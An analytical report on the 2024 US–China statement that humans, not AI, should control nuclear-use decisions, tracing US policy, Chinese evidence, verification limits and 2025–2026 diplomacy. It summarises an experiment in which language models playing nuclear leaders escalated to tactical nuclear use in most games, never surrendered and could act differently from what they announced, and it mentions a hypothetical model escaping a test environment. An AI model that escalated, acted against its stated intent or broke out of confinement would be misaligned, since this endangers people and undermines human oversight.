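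| American rule | Steps it covers | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and executing a decision to start or end nuclear use | Declared policy, which a president can change | NSPM-11 does not name it, and it predates NSM-25 |
| White House framework, October 2024 | Nearly the same | Binding on agencies | Almost certainly rescinded in June 2026 |
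| Section 1638, December 2024 | Executing the decision, validating orders, how the weapons function | Statement of policy in a statute, with no penalty | In force; a presidential memorandum cannot repeal it |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Would be a binding ban | Not law by mid-October 2026 |

The draft in the last row would turn something very close to the Lima sentence into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Four members of Congress from both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Eight days before the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill that would ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. The committee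 left that ban out, which suggests that American politicians are more willing to bar AI from launch decisions than from planning.

The bill's prospects were uncertain. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two chambers' versions as of mid-October, when the full House had passed its bill but the Senate's had only cleared committee. The House committee's version deferred much more to the Pentagon on autonomous weapons and military AI.

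AI suppliers' own terms of use are unlikely to limit how AI is used in US nuclear forces. Liang reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. If a commercial model were used in nuclear planning, any limits on its use would therefore have to come from law or military policy. The only law specifically on AI in nuclear command is Section 1638, which is mildly worded.

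The Pentagon's general directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, adds little. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't clearly define them. The Pentagon put the rule more strongly in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026. But the directive covers weapons, so even a strict version would not necessarily apply to software that interprets a radar signal for a president.

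### What Strategic Command wants AI for

Officers at Strategic Command have talked openly about AI, but more about what they want from it than about what they have installed. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that AI would help leaders make decisions but that the military must never let it make those decisions. According to Salem's *STRATCOM*, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's 2026 symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising the whole nuclear force.

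The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* gives the fullest list of intended uses, drawing on Air Force and Space Force officials. They want AI to speed up decision-making and to get orders to the forces quickly and securely. They also see uses for it in processing intelligence and managing maintenance and logistics. On the narrow reading, the Lima sentence restricts none of these uses. On the broad reading, using AI to speed up decision-making would need conditions, because the software would also influence decisions about nuclear war.

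The same officials said that humans would always be in the loop "or at least on" it. This promise is weaker than the one in the 2022 review, because a machine with a person only on the loop can act without that person's approval. The officials also ruled out letting a machine alone decide to use nuclear weapons, so they may have meant supporting tasks. But the remark illustrates how an official can sincerely support "human control" and mean less by it than the published policy requires.

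The modernisation programme makes the choice of wording more urgent. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, treats AI as part of the effort to renew the American command system. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) notes that AI could improve how the early-warning system processes, verifies and presents information, stages that the Lima sentence does not clearly cover.

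### What outsiders can establish about China

The Pentagon's annual report on China, published in December 2025, describes Chinese early warning in more detail than any Chinese document. According to the report, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then track the missile. In December 2024, a month after Lima, Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon took as a sign that they could launch rapidly from silos.

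If an American submarine fired missiles that would land in 15 minutes, and the alert came four minutes after launch, Chinese officers would have roughly 11 minutes to assess the warning, reach the Central Military Commission, obtain a decision and launch their own missiles.

American sensors can observe the launches and satellites. The alert times are estimates about equipment. The claim that China would launch on warning in a real crisis is an inference from the equipment and the drills, which Kristensen and colleagues doubt. Concluding that China has also automated the decision requires a further inference, that it would use automation to meet the need for speed, and no public evidence directly supports that.

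Chinese military writing discusses motives for using AI and doubts about it, but does not describe the launch system. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Sciences, describes launching a nuclear counterattack after confirming that enemy missiles are on their way but before they land. It therefore treats confirmation as a condition of launch, but does not specify how much of that work software could do.

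Some officers expected machines to do much more in conventional war. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, quotes a scholar at an army command college who predicted that combat would become too fast for the human brain, so people would have to hand most decisions to intelligent machines. If Chinese nuclear planners adopted that view, the Lima sentence would be a real restriction on them. But the prediction was about battlefields in general, and it came from one military academic's article rather than a military plan.

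*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found a more cautious mood. It found defence experts who doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough and thought the military lacked the data, sensors and networks to use them well. Yuan also found low trust among Chinese analysts. This limited evidence suggests reluctance, but journal articles are an imperfect guide because authors may exaggerate problems to attract research money, and the people who run nuclear command have good reason not to publish.

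China may have a programme that the Lima sentence forbids, but nobody outside the Chinese government can show that it had one in 2024 or has one now. The Washington Times (2026) reported Correll's testimony to Congress that AI, autonomous weapons and new sensors were changing the character of war and affecting American planning. That general concern about Chinese and other forces is not evidence about who or what would order a Chinese launch.

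### How a person can decide without being in control

Requiring a person to make the decision protects against a machine that launches on its own, but much less against one that leaves the person no choice but to agree. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes how current AI could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. All of this could happen without anyone delegating the decision to AI.

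If AI software assesses a warning in one minute instead of five, a leader could have four more minutes to think. Partly for this reason, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes opportunities as well as risks in bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command. But a military can also use those minutes in other ways, such as planning on a later warning or dropping slower checks. And if each side believes the other has become faster, both may feel they have to decide sooner.

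Filtering is harder to avoid, because someone or something has to reduce the output of hundreds of sensors to a judgment about whether an attack is under way. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the data from the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected nothing. That check worked because people could still get the original data and understand it. An AI system that merges the feeds into a single conclusion might be right more often than the old displays but make this kind of check harder.

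GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports Correll as saying that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions. An enemy who corrupted that information could influence a nuclear decision without taking over a launch system. The president would still make the decision, but based on false information.

Undue trust is partly a mistake about probability. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, while the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Over a million days, the system would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, so any given alarm would almost certainly be false even though the system is right on 99.9 per cent of days.

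A second sensor that is equally reliable and fails independently would raise a false alarm at the same time as the first on only one day in a million, so a double alarm would be about as likely to be real as false. But if one AI model interprets both sensors and makes the same mistake with both, the chance that the attack is real falls back to about one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, and in a grave crisis the chance of an attack would be much higher. But a leader who hears "two sources confirm, 99.9 per cent confidence" could not tell whether the two confirmations were independent without knowing how the software works.

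### Experiments on trust and escalation

Researchers have measured some of these effects in settings much simpler than a nuclear crisis. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the best informed. The volunteers had nothing at stake and most were not soldiers, so the study cannot predict what a president would do. But it suggests that brief training might produce too much confidence in AI, and a head of state is unlikely to have time for longer training.

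In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. It could take a different action from the one it had announced.

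At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but full strategic attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying for anyone who wants a model's advice in a short crisis.

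Twenty-one games are a small sample. One researcher designed both the scenarios and the ladder, and that design may have encouraged the models to treat nuclear use as an ordinary move in a contest. Newer models have since replaced all three. The models also played leaders, the role that the Lima sentence most clearly rules out for AI. Payne's results matter for the sentence only if a model acting as an adviser would recommend what it chose as a leader and people would follow the recommendation, and his games tested neither condition.

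Another experiment bears on the sceptics' claim that no government would want to automate its launch decision. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. They reason that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because the leader could always back down, and that a machine that launches automatically removes that option. In research released in 2025, they tested the idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and made nuclear threats. Threats that relied on an automated launch system could seem more credible than others and made participants more willing to back down.

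Schwartz and Horowitz regard such a system as extremely dangerous, and people may not act in a crisis as they answer in a survey. But the results weaken the claim that the two countries gave up nothing of value in the Lima sentence. If automation could make a threat more believable, a state that renounces it gives up a possible means of coercion, even one it never planned to use. The sacrifice is small because the state could secretly return to the idea, though it would have to reveal the system for it to make a threat more believable.

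### Why nobody can simply inspect the software

Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors have nothing similar to count in software. If they were shown the code, they would not know whether it was the version in use, and a technician could replace it after they left. Mathematical fingerprints can prove that two copies of a program are identical, but inspectors would have to take one of the fingerprints from the live system, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival connect equipment to its launch computers.

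The inspection could also do harm, because someone who learns exactly how a command system recognises an attack or authenticates an order also learns how to deceive or disable it. China would probably see more danger in opening its system than the United States would, because it has a smaller arsenal and relies more on concealment.

Even full access to a modern AI system might not be enough to confirm human control. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, and reading them does not reveal how it will respond to an unfamiliar radar track. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that large models are opaque and become harder to debug as they grow more complex. Human control also depends on how officers treat the output, how long they have to decide and whether they can safely disagree with it,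 and inspecting the code would not show any of these.

The United States and China made an earlier unverifiable promise about nuclear software in June 1998, when Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that they would no longer aim their strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. The promise was a political gesture that did not constrain either force, and crews could have restored the targets within minutes. A more useful version of the Lima sentence would have to give each side something it could at least partly observe or test.

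Four measures could do some of this without access to the live system.

| Measure | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What a government is prepared to defend in public, and when its wording changes | What officers do or what the software does |
| Exchanged definitions | Which steps each side includes in "human control" | Whether either side meets its own definition |
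| Descriptions of procedure | Who checks a warning, against which sources, and who can reject it | Whether people follow the procedure, or whether a secret system exists beside it |
| Exercises with observers | Whether the people present can question and overrule software in a staged case | How they would behave in a real attack, or with different software |

Published doctrine is the easiest of these, but the American record shows how easily it can be withdrawn. The White House issued a clear rule in October 2024 and withdrew it 19 months later through two words, "associated guidance", in a memorandum on other subjects. Still, publication allowed foreigners to notice the withdrawal. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, described the rescission of NSM-25 that same month. If China published a comparable rule and later dropped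 it, Washington would at least have something specific to ask about.

Definitions would help because, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out, even "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and people use competing terms interchangeably. China has worked on such differences before, leading the five recognised nuclear powers in compiling a glossary of nuclear terms published in 2015. The United States could start from NSPM-11, which defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Applied to nuclear command, that definition would go beyond the Lima sentence by requiring that someone be able to detect and correct a mistaken warning before it reached the leader.

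The two countries could go further by exchanging procedures, without revealing code. Each side might state, for example, that no single model may interpret both of the sensors that confirm an attack, or that an officer must be able to see the original data. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) says agreements need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". Perry World House suggests that an agreement could refer to commercial standards and testing practices instead of classified programmes, because much military AI has commercial origins and some of these standards and practices are already public. Its analysts also think that militaries absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain relevant for years. A government could still lie about its procedures, but it would have to give details that defectors or intercepted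 messages might contradict.

Foreign observers have been allowed to watch missile-warning data at least once. The United States and Russia feared that computers might fail at the turn of the year 2000, so Russian officers monitored the data alongside American officers at a temporary centre on an air base in Colorado. The United States chose which data they saw, and they never entered the real command post. The United States and China could adapt this arrangement to AI by building a mock warning centre, feeding its software a false attack, and letting visitors watch whether the staff catch the error and how long they take. The hosts would choose capable staff and a scenario they expected them to pass, but if the staff failed anyway, both sides would learn something they could not have found by reading each other's code.

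## What the two governments did next, January 2025 to December 2026

There is no public record of the American and Chinese governments jointly repeating the Lima sentence in the two years after the meeting. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, and Xi twice called for all AI to remain under human control. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government seems to have published a text containing it.

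News reports on these events tend not to distinguish between repeating the Lima sentence, widening it and implementing it. The two governments would repeat it by affirming again that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They would widen it by applying human control to other weapons, other decisions or AI in general. They would implement it through steps such as agreeing on a definition, changing a military procedure, or sending officers to discuss how each side checks a missile warning.

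| Meeting | American account of AI | Chinese account of AI | Nuclear decisions named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | None; the fact sheet is about trade | AI in a list of areas for cooperation | No |
| Beijing, 14–15 May 2026 | None | Absent from Xi's later summary of what the two sides had agreed | No |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | An "AI" dialogue and the same channel; AI "must be kept under human control" | No |
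| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi | Bessent's spoken account of an agreement on military AI | Xi's call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | No |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026, with Putin | Joint declaration that does not mention AI | The same declaration | No, but it promises a dialogue on nuclear risks |

### Disarmament proposals and a trade deal in 2025

The official AI talks that began in Geneva in May 2024 seem to have ended after one round. The two sides agreed that August to hold a second, but neither appears to have announced one before Biden left office or during Trump's first year back. There is also no public sign that the arms control talks China suspended in July 2024 resumed in 2025. Officials may have met quietly, but both governments had announced the Geneva meeting and published accounts of it, so a second round on that scale would probably have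 become public.

Trump wanted to talk to China about reducing the number of nuclear weapons. Three days after taking office, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would like to see denuclearisation, and that Russia and China should be part of it. In February he suggested that the three countries halve their military budgets. Beijing had been refusing to discuss its arsenal for years, and in August a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "neither reasonable nor realistic" to ask China to join disarmament negotiations with the United States and Russia. Beijing had probably accepted the Lima sentence because it didn't mention the number of weapons, but that omission also made the sentence of little use to Trump.

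Trump and Xi met for the first time in Trump's second term on 30 October 2025, in Busan, South Korea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the result as a trade and economic deal, with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), Xi listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could work together, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. His mention of AI was too general to count as repeating or widening the Lima sentence.

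Shortly before the Busan meeting, Trump wrote on social media that he was ordering the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order did not conflict with the Lima sentence, which concerned decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it made the meeting an unpromising occasion to restate a principle of nuclear restraint.

Just after the summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, in Kuala Lumpur and then announced that they had agreed to set up military channels to keep problems from escalating. Hegseth did not connect the channels to AI, but such channels involve the armed forces, which neither government had officially included in the Geneva talks.

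Neither president disowned the Lima sentence in 2025 either. Presidents seldom restate points from a predecessor's readouts, and Trump had little political reason to revive one of Biden's, so the silence is weak evidence that his administration rejected the principle. It is better evidence that nobody in either government was working on it, because a working group or an exchange of definitions would have needed an announcement to give it authority, though even that is not certain.

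### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the summit produced few major new deals. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It discusses nuclear weapons only in relation to other countries, saying that the two leaders agreed that Iran cannot have one and confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea.

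The fact sheet also says the presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which could be mistaken for a statement of nuclear policy. In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side could gain by striking first, so neither feels pressed to launch in a crisis. Human control over the launch decision would be an obvious part of that. But the fact sheet follows the phrase with commercial items, including a board of trade, a board of investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm exports.

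According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi later listed what the relationship was supposed to rest on: respect for each other's sovereignty and core interests, fair competition without a search for "unilateral absolute advantage", and equal treatment. None of these refers to weapons. Wang did not apply the second to an arms race in AI, though it could be stretched to cover one. In context, the phrase "strategic stability" describes the political relationship as a whole.

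AI was an issue between the two governments that year. The Los Angeles Times article in which attendees recalled the Geneva talks was about fears of an AI breakthrough pushing the two countries to talk again. But when Xi summarised the May meeting in September, he credited it with the new description of the relationship and mentioned no step on AI. He also spoke that month of "continuing" a dialogue on AI, so Beijing may have counted some earlier exchange, perhaps in May or in the trade negotiations. Nothing public suggests that such an exchange dealt with nuclear decisions.

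### The Washington summit and the AI dialogue

AI talks restarted through the trade negotiators. The weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic negotiations, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussion as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues" and called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Both governments had used similar terms for the Geneva talks in their Lima accounts.

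Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House's account of the outcome, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has three sentences on AI, which the Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to these, the two governments had "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on the technology's possible benefits and risks, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a channel between them for "SI incidents". Trump says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

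China's State Council published nearly the same three sentences a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them. In the Chinese version the two sides agreed "on the establishment of" the dialogue, which suggests that it did not exist yet, while in the American version they had already established it. The Chinese version schedules the next exchange "in" November, while the American version has "by" November. The Chinese version also uses "AI" throughout, although the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead.

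The dialogue was a real step, since the two governments had apparently held no regular official talks on AI for more than two years. But its declared subject is the risks and benefits of AI in general, and neither version of the three sentences mentions weapons, nuclear decisions or human control. The nuclear issue that The Korea Times reports from the American fact sheet is Iran's programme, which is also the only nuclear issue in Wang Yi's briefing on the visit.

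China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also mentions human control in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). It reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse", then added, "AI must be kept under human control."

Lonergan sees an echo of the Lima sentence in this. Both use the words "human control", and Xi's rule is wider in the sense that it applies to AI generally, which would include AI that helps run a nuclear force. Yet there are two reasons to be cautious about treating it as a development of what Biden and Xi affirmed. First, the ministry attributes the line to Xi alone and does not report that Trump accepted it. Second, the sentences around it, on a "people-centered approach" and developing AI "for good", come from China's general language on AI governance, and China's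 2021 position paper had already required human control of "relevant weapon systems", so Xi could have said the same thing without the Lima meeting.

The line is also broader and less precise than the Lima sentence, which covers one decision, so readers can at least ask who makes it. Keeping all AI under human control could mean that developers can shut down a model, that censors can check what a chatbot writes, or that an officer approves a strike. A government could support all three and still disagree with another about software in a missile-warning centre.

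### What the incident channel could do

The channel for incidents sounds like the part of the September agreement most relevant to nuclear danger. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 hotline was actually a text link, set up after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between the two leaders.

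Berkowitz also points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The original American proposal was narrower, covering AI incidents that counted as national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The published texts refer only to "incidents". By mid-November, EconoTimes still could not find a public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

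These gaps matter greatly for nuclear incidents. An alert sent within a few hours could still be useful if a company's model broke out of a test environment and attacked foreign computers. But if an AI system in an early-warning centre mistook something in a satellite image for a missile launch, the incident might last ten minutes. A channel could help only if trained people answered it at any hour and could reach the officers assessing the warning. A government would also have to be willing to admit during the incident that its warning system had made a mistake.

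In an agreement for roughly this situation, signed in September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, in cases that could create a risk of nuclear war. A US–China version that also covered errors by AI would clearly implement the Lima sentence, or at least its broad reading, because it would help people question what a machine had reported. The September agreement between the United States and China could develop into something similar, but so far it mentions neither missile warning nor any duty to report.

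Experience also gives some reason to doubt whether anyone would answer, because China treats opening a channel and using it as separate political decisions. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. But Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023.

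CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the summit to accelerate work on communications between their militaries in a crisis. Military communications got much less attention than the AI channel, but they would probably be more useful if an AI system caused a nuclear scare, because they would involve the armed forces that might be about to react. CBS News treats this work as separate from the AI channel and does not connect it to software or nuclear warning.

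American officials also set limits on where the AI talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Neither position rules out an agreement on nuclear command, which would bind the two countries' armed forces and not AI companies, but both suggest the administration was more comfortable exchanging views and warnings than writing rules. Beijing described the talks in equally broad terms. The headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) presents them as a way to advance the technology.

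### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what the new dialogue was for. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share methods of testing AI. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gave a fuller text, in which Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted a passage from the same speech in which he treated the dialogue as established and the incident channel as something the two sides were still setting up.

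American officials had reportedly sought an exchange of information on testing before Lima but did not get it. The exchange was now on the agenda, though the emphasis had moved to models that companies release. If it takes place, China will be discussing a subject that the Lima sentence did not cover. However, commercial testing is much less sensitive than nuclear command, so progress on it would not show that Beijing had become willing to describe its warning systems.

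Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside that year's APEC summit. The following day, back in Washington, Bessent gave an interview to the business channel CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in slightly different ways:

- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
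- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement is considerably broader than the Lima sentence. Launching a nuclear weapon is clearly a major military action, so the agreement would cover what Biden and Xi affirmed, but it would also apply to conventional war. For example, it would forbid an AI system from starting a large conventional strike on the other side's nuclear command posts unless a human took part, which the Lima sentence does not clearly forbid.

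However, Bessent's wording is weaker than the Lima sentence in another respect, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. An officer who watches a screen and could in theory press a stop button is involved, and so is a leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system a month before the attack. Taken literally, "decisions that SI makes" even implies that the machine decides and a human joins in. Bessent was speaking off the cuff on television and may not have meant that. But officials with a negotiated text could quote its exact verb, and Bessent's wording changed from one answer to the next, which suggests that he was summarising a conversation.

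The first version also applies to "any" military decision, while the second applies only to "major" actions. An air-defence system that fires at incoming drones by itself would break the first rule but might comply with the second. Both countries have strong reasons to want fast automatic defences, so their armed forces could much more plausibly accept the second version.

### Does anything confirm it?

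The official Chinese account does not mention Bessent's agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua reports this only as Xi's statement, whereas it says explicitly that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship. Its summary of Trump's remarks covers Taiwan and the general state of relations but not AI. The account mentions neither military decisions nor nuclear weapons.

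No White House text appears to confirm the agreement either. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, attributed the claim to the US government and noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The headline's "in charge" is firmer than Bessent's quoted words, which were about humans being involved. Reporters had similarly made the Lima sentence sound firmer than it was.

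The lack of a text does not prove that there was no agreement. After the Lima meeting, China's short readout left out two clauses on AI that the foreign ministry published under its own name less than four hours later. Bessent had taken part in the preparations, spoke within a day of the meeting and described something close to what Xi is on record as wanting. There is no sign that Beijing contradicted him, but in Chinese practice, declining to correct a friendly foreign official carries little risk and does not commit anyone to his version.

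There are also reasons to doubt Bessent's account. He presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, which gave him a reason to make it sound solid. The White House had claimed in September that Xi agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese texts kept using "AI". In public in Shenzhen, Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A president can oppose rules for companies and still want humans in charge of armies, but these public statements would not have led a reader to think that the two men had just agreed on a rule for military AI.

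Trump and Xi most likely talked about military AI, found that neither wanted machines starting wars, and did not take it further. Bessent's account would then be roughly true, but there would still be no agreed text. The Lima sentence seems fairly solid by comparison because, although it defined no terms, both governments published the same words about nuclear weapons within about a day.

It is also unclear whether the SI Dialogue held its promised exchange. The talks were still due on 17 November. The Korea Times had suggested in September that "the next exchange" might simply mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue. If a conversation between presidents counts, the exchange took place on 19 November and both sides met their deadline. If the exchange required a session between officials with an agenda, none had been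 publicly reported by early December, though one could have happened in private, as much of the negotiation before Lima did. Without a list of participants or a summary, outsiders cannot tell whether such a session covered nuclear decisions.

### The declaration with Russia

Xinhua posted its account of the Trump–Xi meeting on the Chinese government's website at 18:51. At 19:14 it published a second document, the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In it, Xi, Trump and Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Its other points concern reform of the United Nations, refined oil supplies and the limits of the International Criminal Court.

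The line about nuclear war repeats one much older than the Lima sentence. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it in Geneva in 1985. The five recognised nuclear powers affirmed it together in January 2022, seven weeks before one of them, Russia, invaded Ukraine. This history suggests that such statements may do little to restrain governments.

The promised dialogue is newer. China had rejected three-way disarmament negotiations as recently as August 2025 but was now willing to discuss nuclear risks with the same two countries. This was a limited change, because reducing risks does not require anyone to reduce warheads or disclose how many they have, and American officials had believed since 2024 that Beijing might talk about nuclear subjects other than the size of its arsenal. Human control, the subject of the Lima sentence, was an early example. Nothing in the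 declaration credits the Lima sentence, and it would be hard to show that the 2024 meeting made the 2026 promise more likely.

In principle, human control belongs on the agenda of this dialogue, because the three presidents promised to discuss nuclear risk reduction and Sullivan had described the Lima sentence in those terms. But the declaration does not mention AI, and the Chinese account of the bilateral meeting does not mention nuclear weapons. The two governments had put AI and nuclear decisions in the same passage in Lima, whereas on a single evening in Shenzhen they dealt with the two subjects in separate documents, and nobody publicly connected them.

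Russia's presence could make the connection harder to restore, because Russia has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements and would have to accept any common definition. Its presence could also make a result more valuable, since Russia and the United States keep nearly all of the world's high-alert warheads, and a rule about AI and launch decisions matters most for forces that can fire within minutes. Talks that included Russia would also be more attractive to China. Sullivan thought China had made a sacrifice in Lima by moving slightly away from Russia, which it would not have to do if Russia took part.

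The declaration sets no date, level or list of participants for the dialogue, so it implements nothing yet. If the three governments meet and someone proposes to discuss AI, the meeting would be the first known official setting since Lima in which the United States and China could discuss the sentence directly.

### Why it matters that Treasury leads

In 2026 the AI talks moved further from the people who run nuclear forces. The Treasury secretary has publicly represented the American side, and his Chinese counterpart in September was the vice premier responsible for the economy. The 2024 talks in Geneva also had no officially listed defence officials, but White House security staff and diplomats led the American team.

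Having trade negotiators handle AI has some advantages. They meet often and have direct access to both presidents. Economic ministries also already deal with the companies and chips involved in much of what worries governments about AI, such as cyberattacks by commercial models. A government might well choose this route to protect AI talks from the next dispute over Taiwan, because China cut off arms control talks over weapons sales to Taiwan, while the economic talks continued through 2026 and produced results that both sides wanted to protect.

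The drawback is that AI safety becomes part of trade bargaining, and export controls had already been a distraction at the Geneva talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent through data centres abroad. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", but he also discussed which Nvidia chips China could buy and called for American companies to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. An official responsible for all these subjects will sometimes have to trade one for another, or at least look as if he might.

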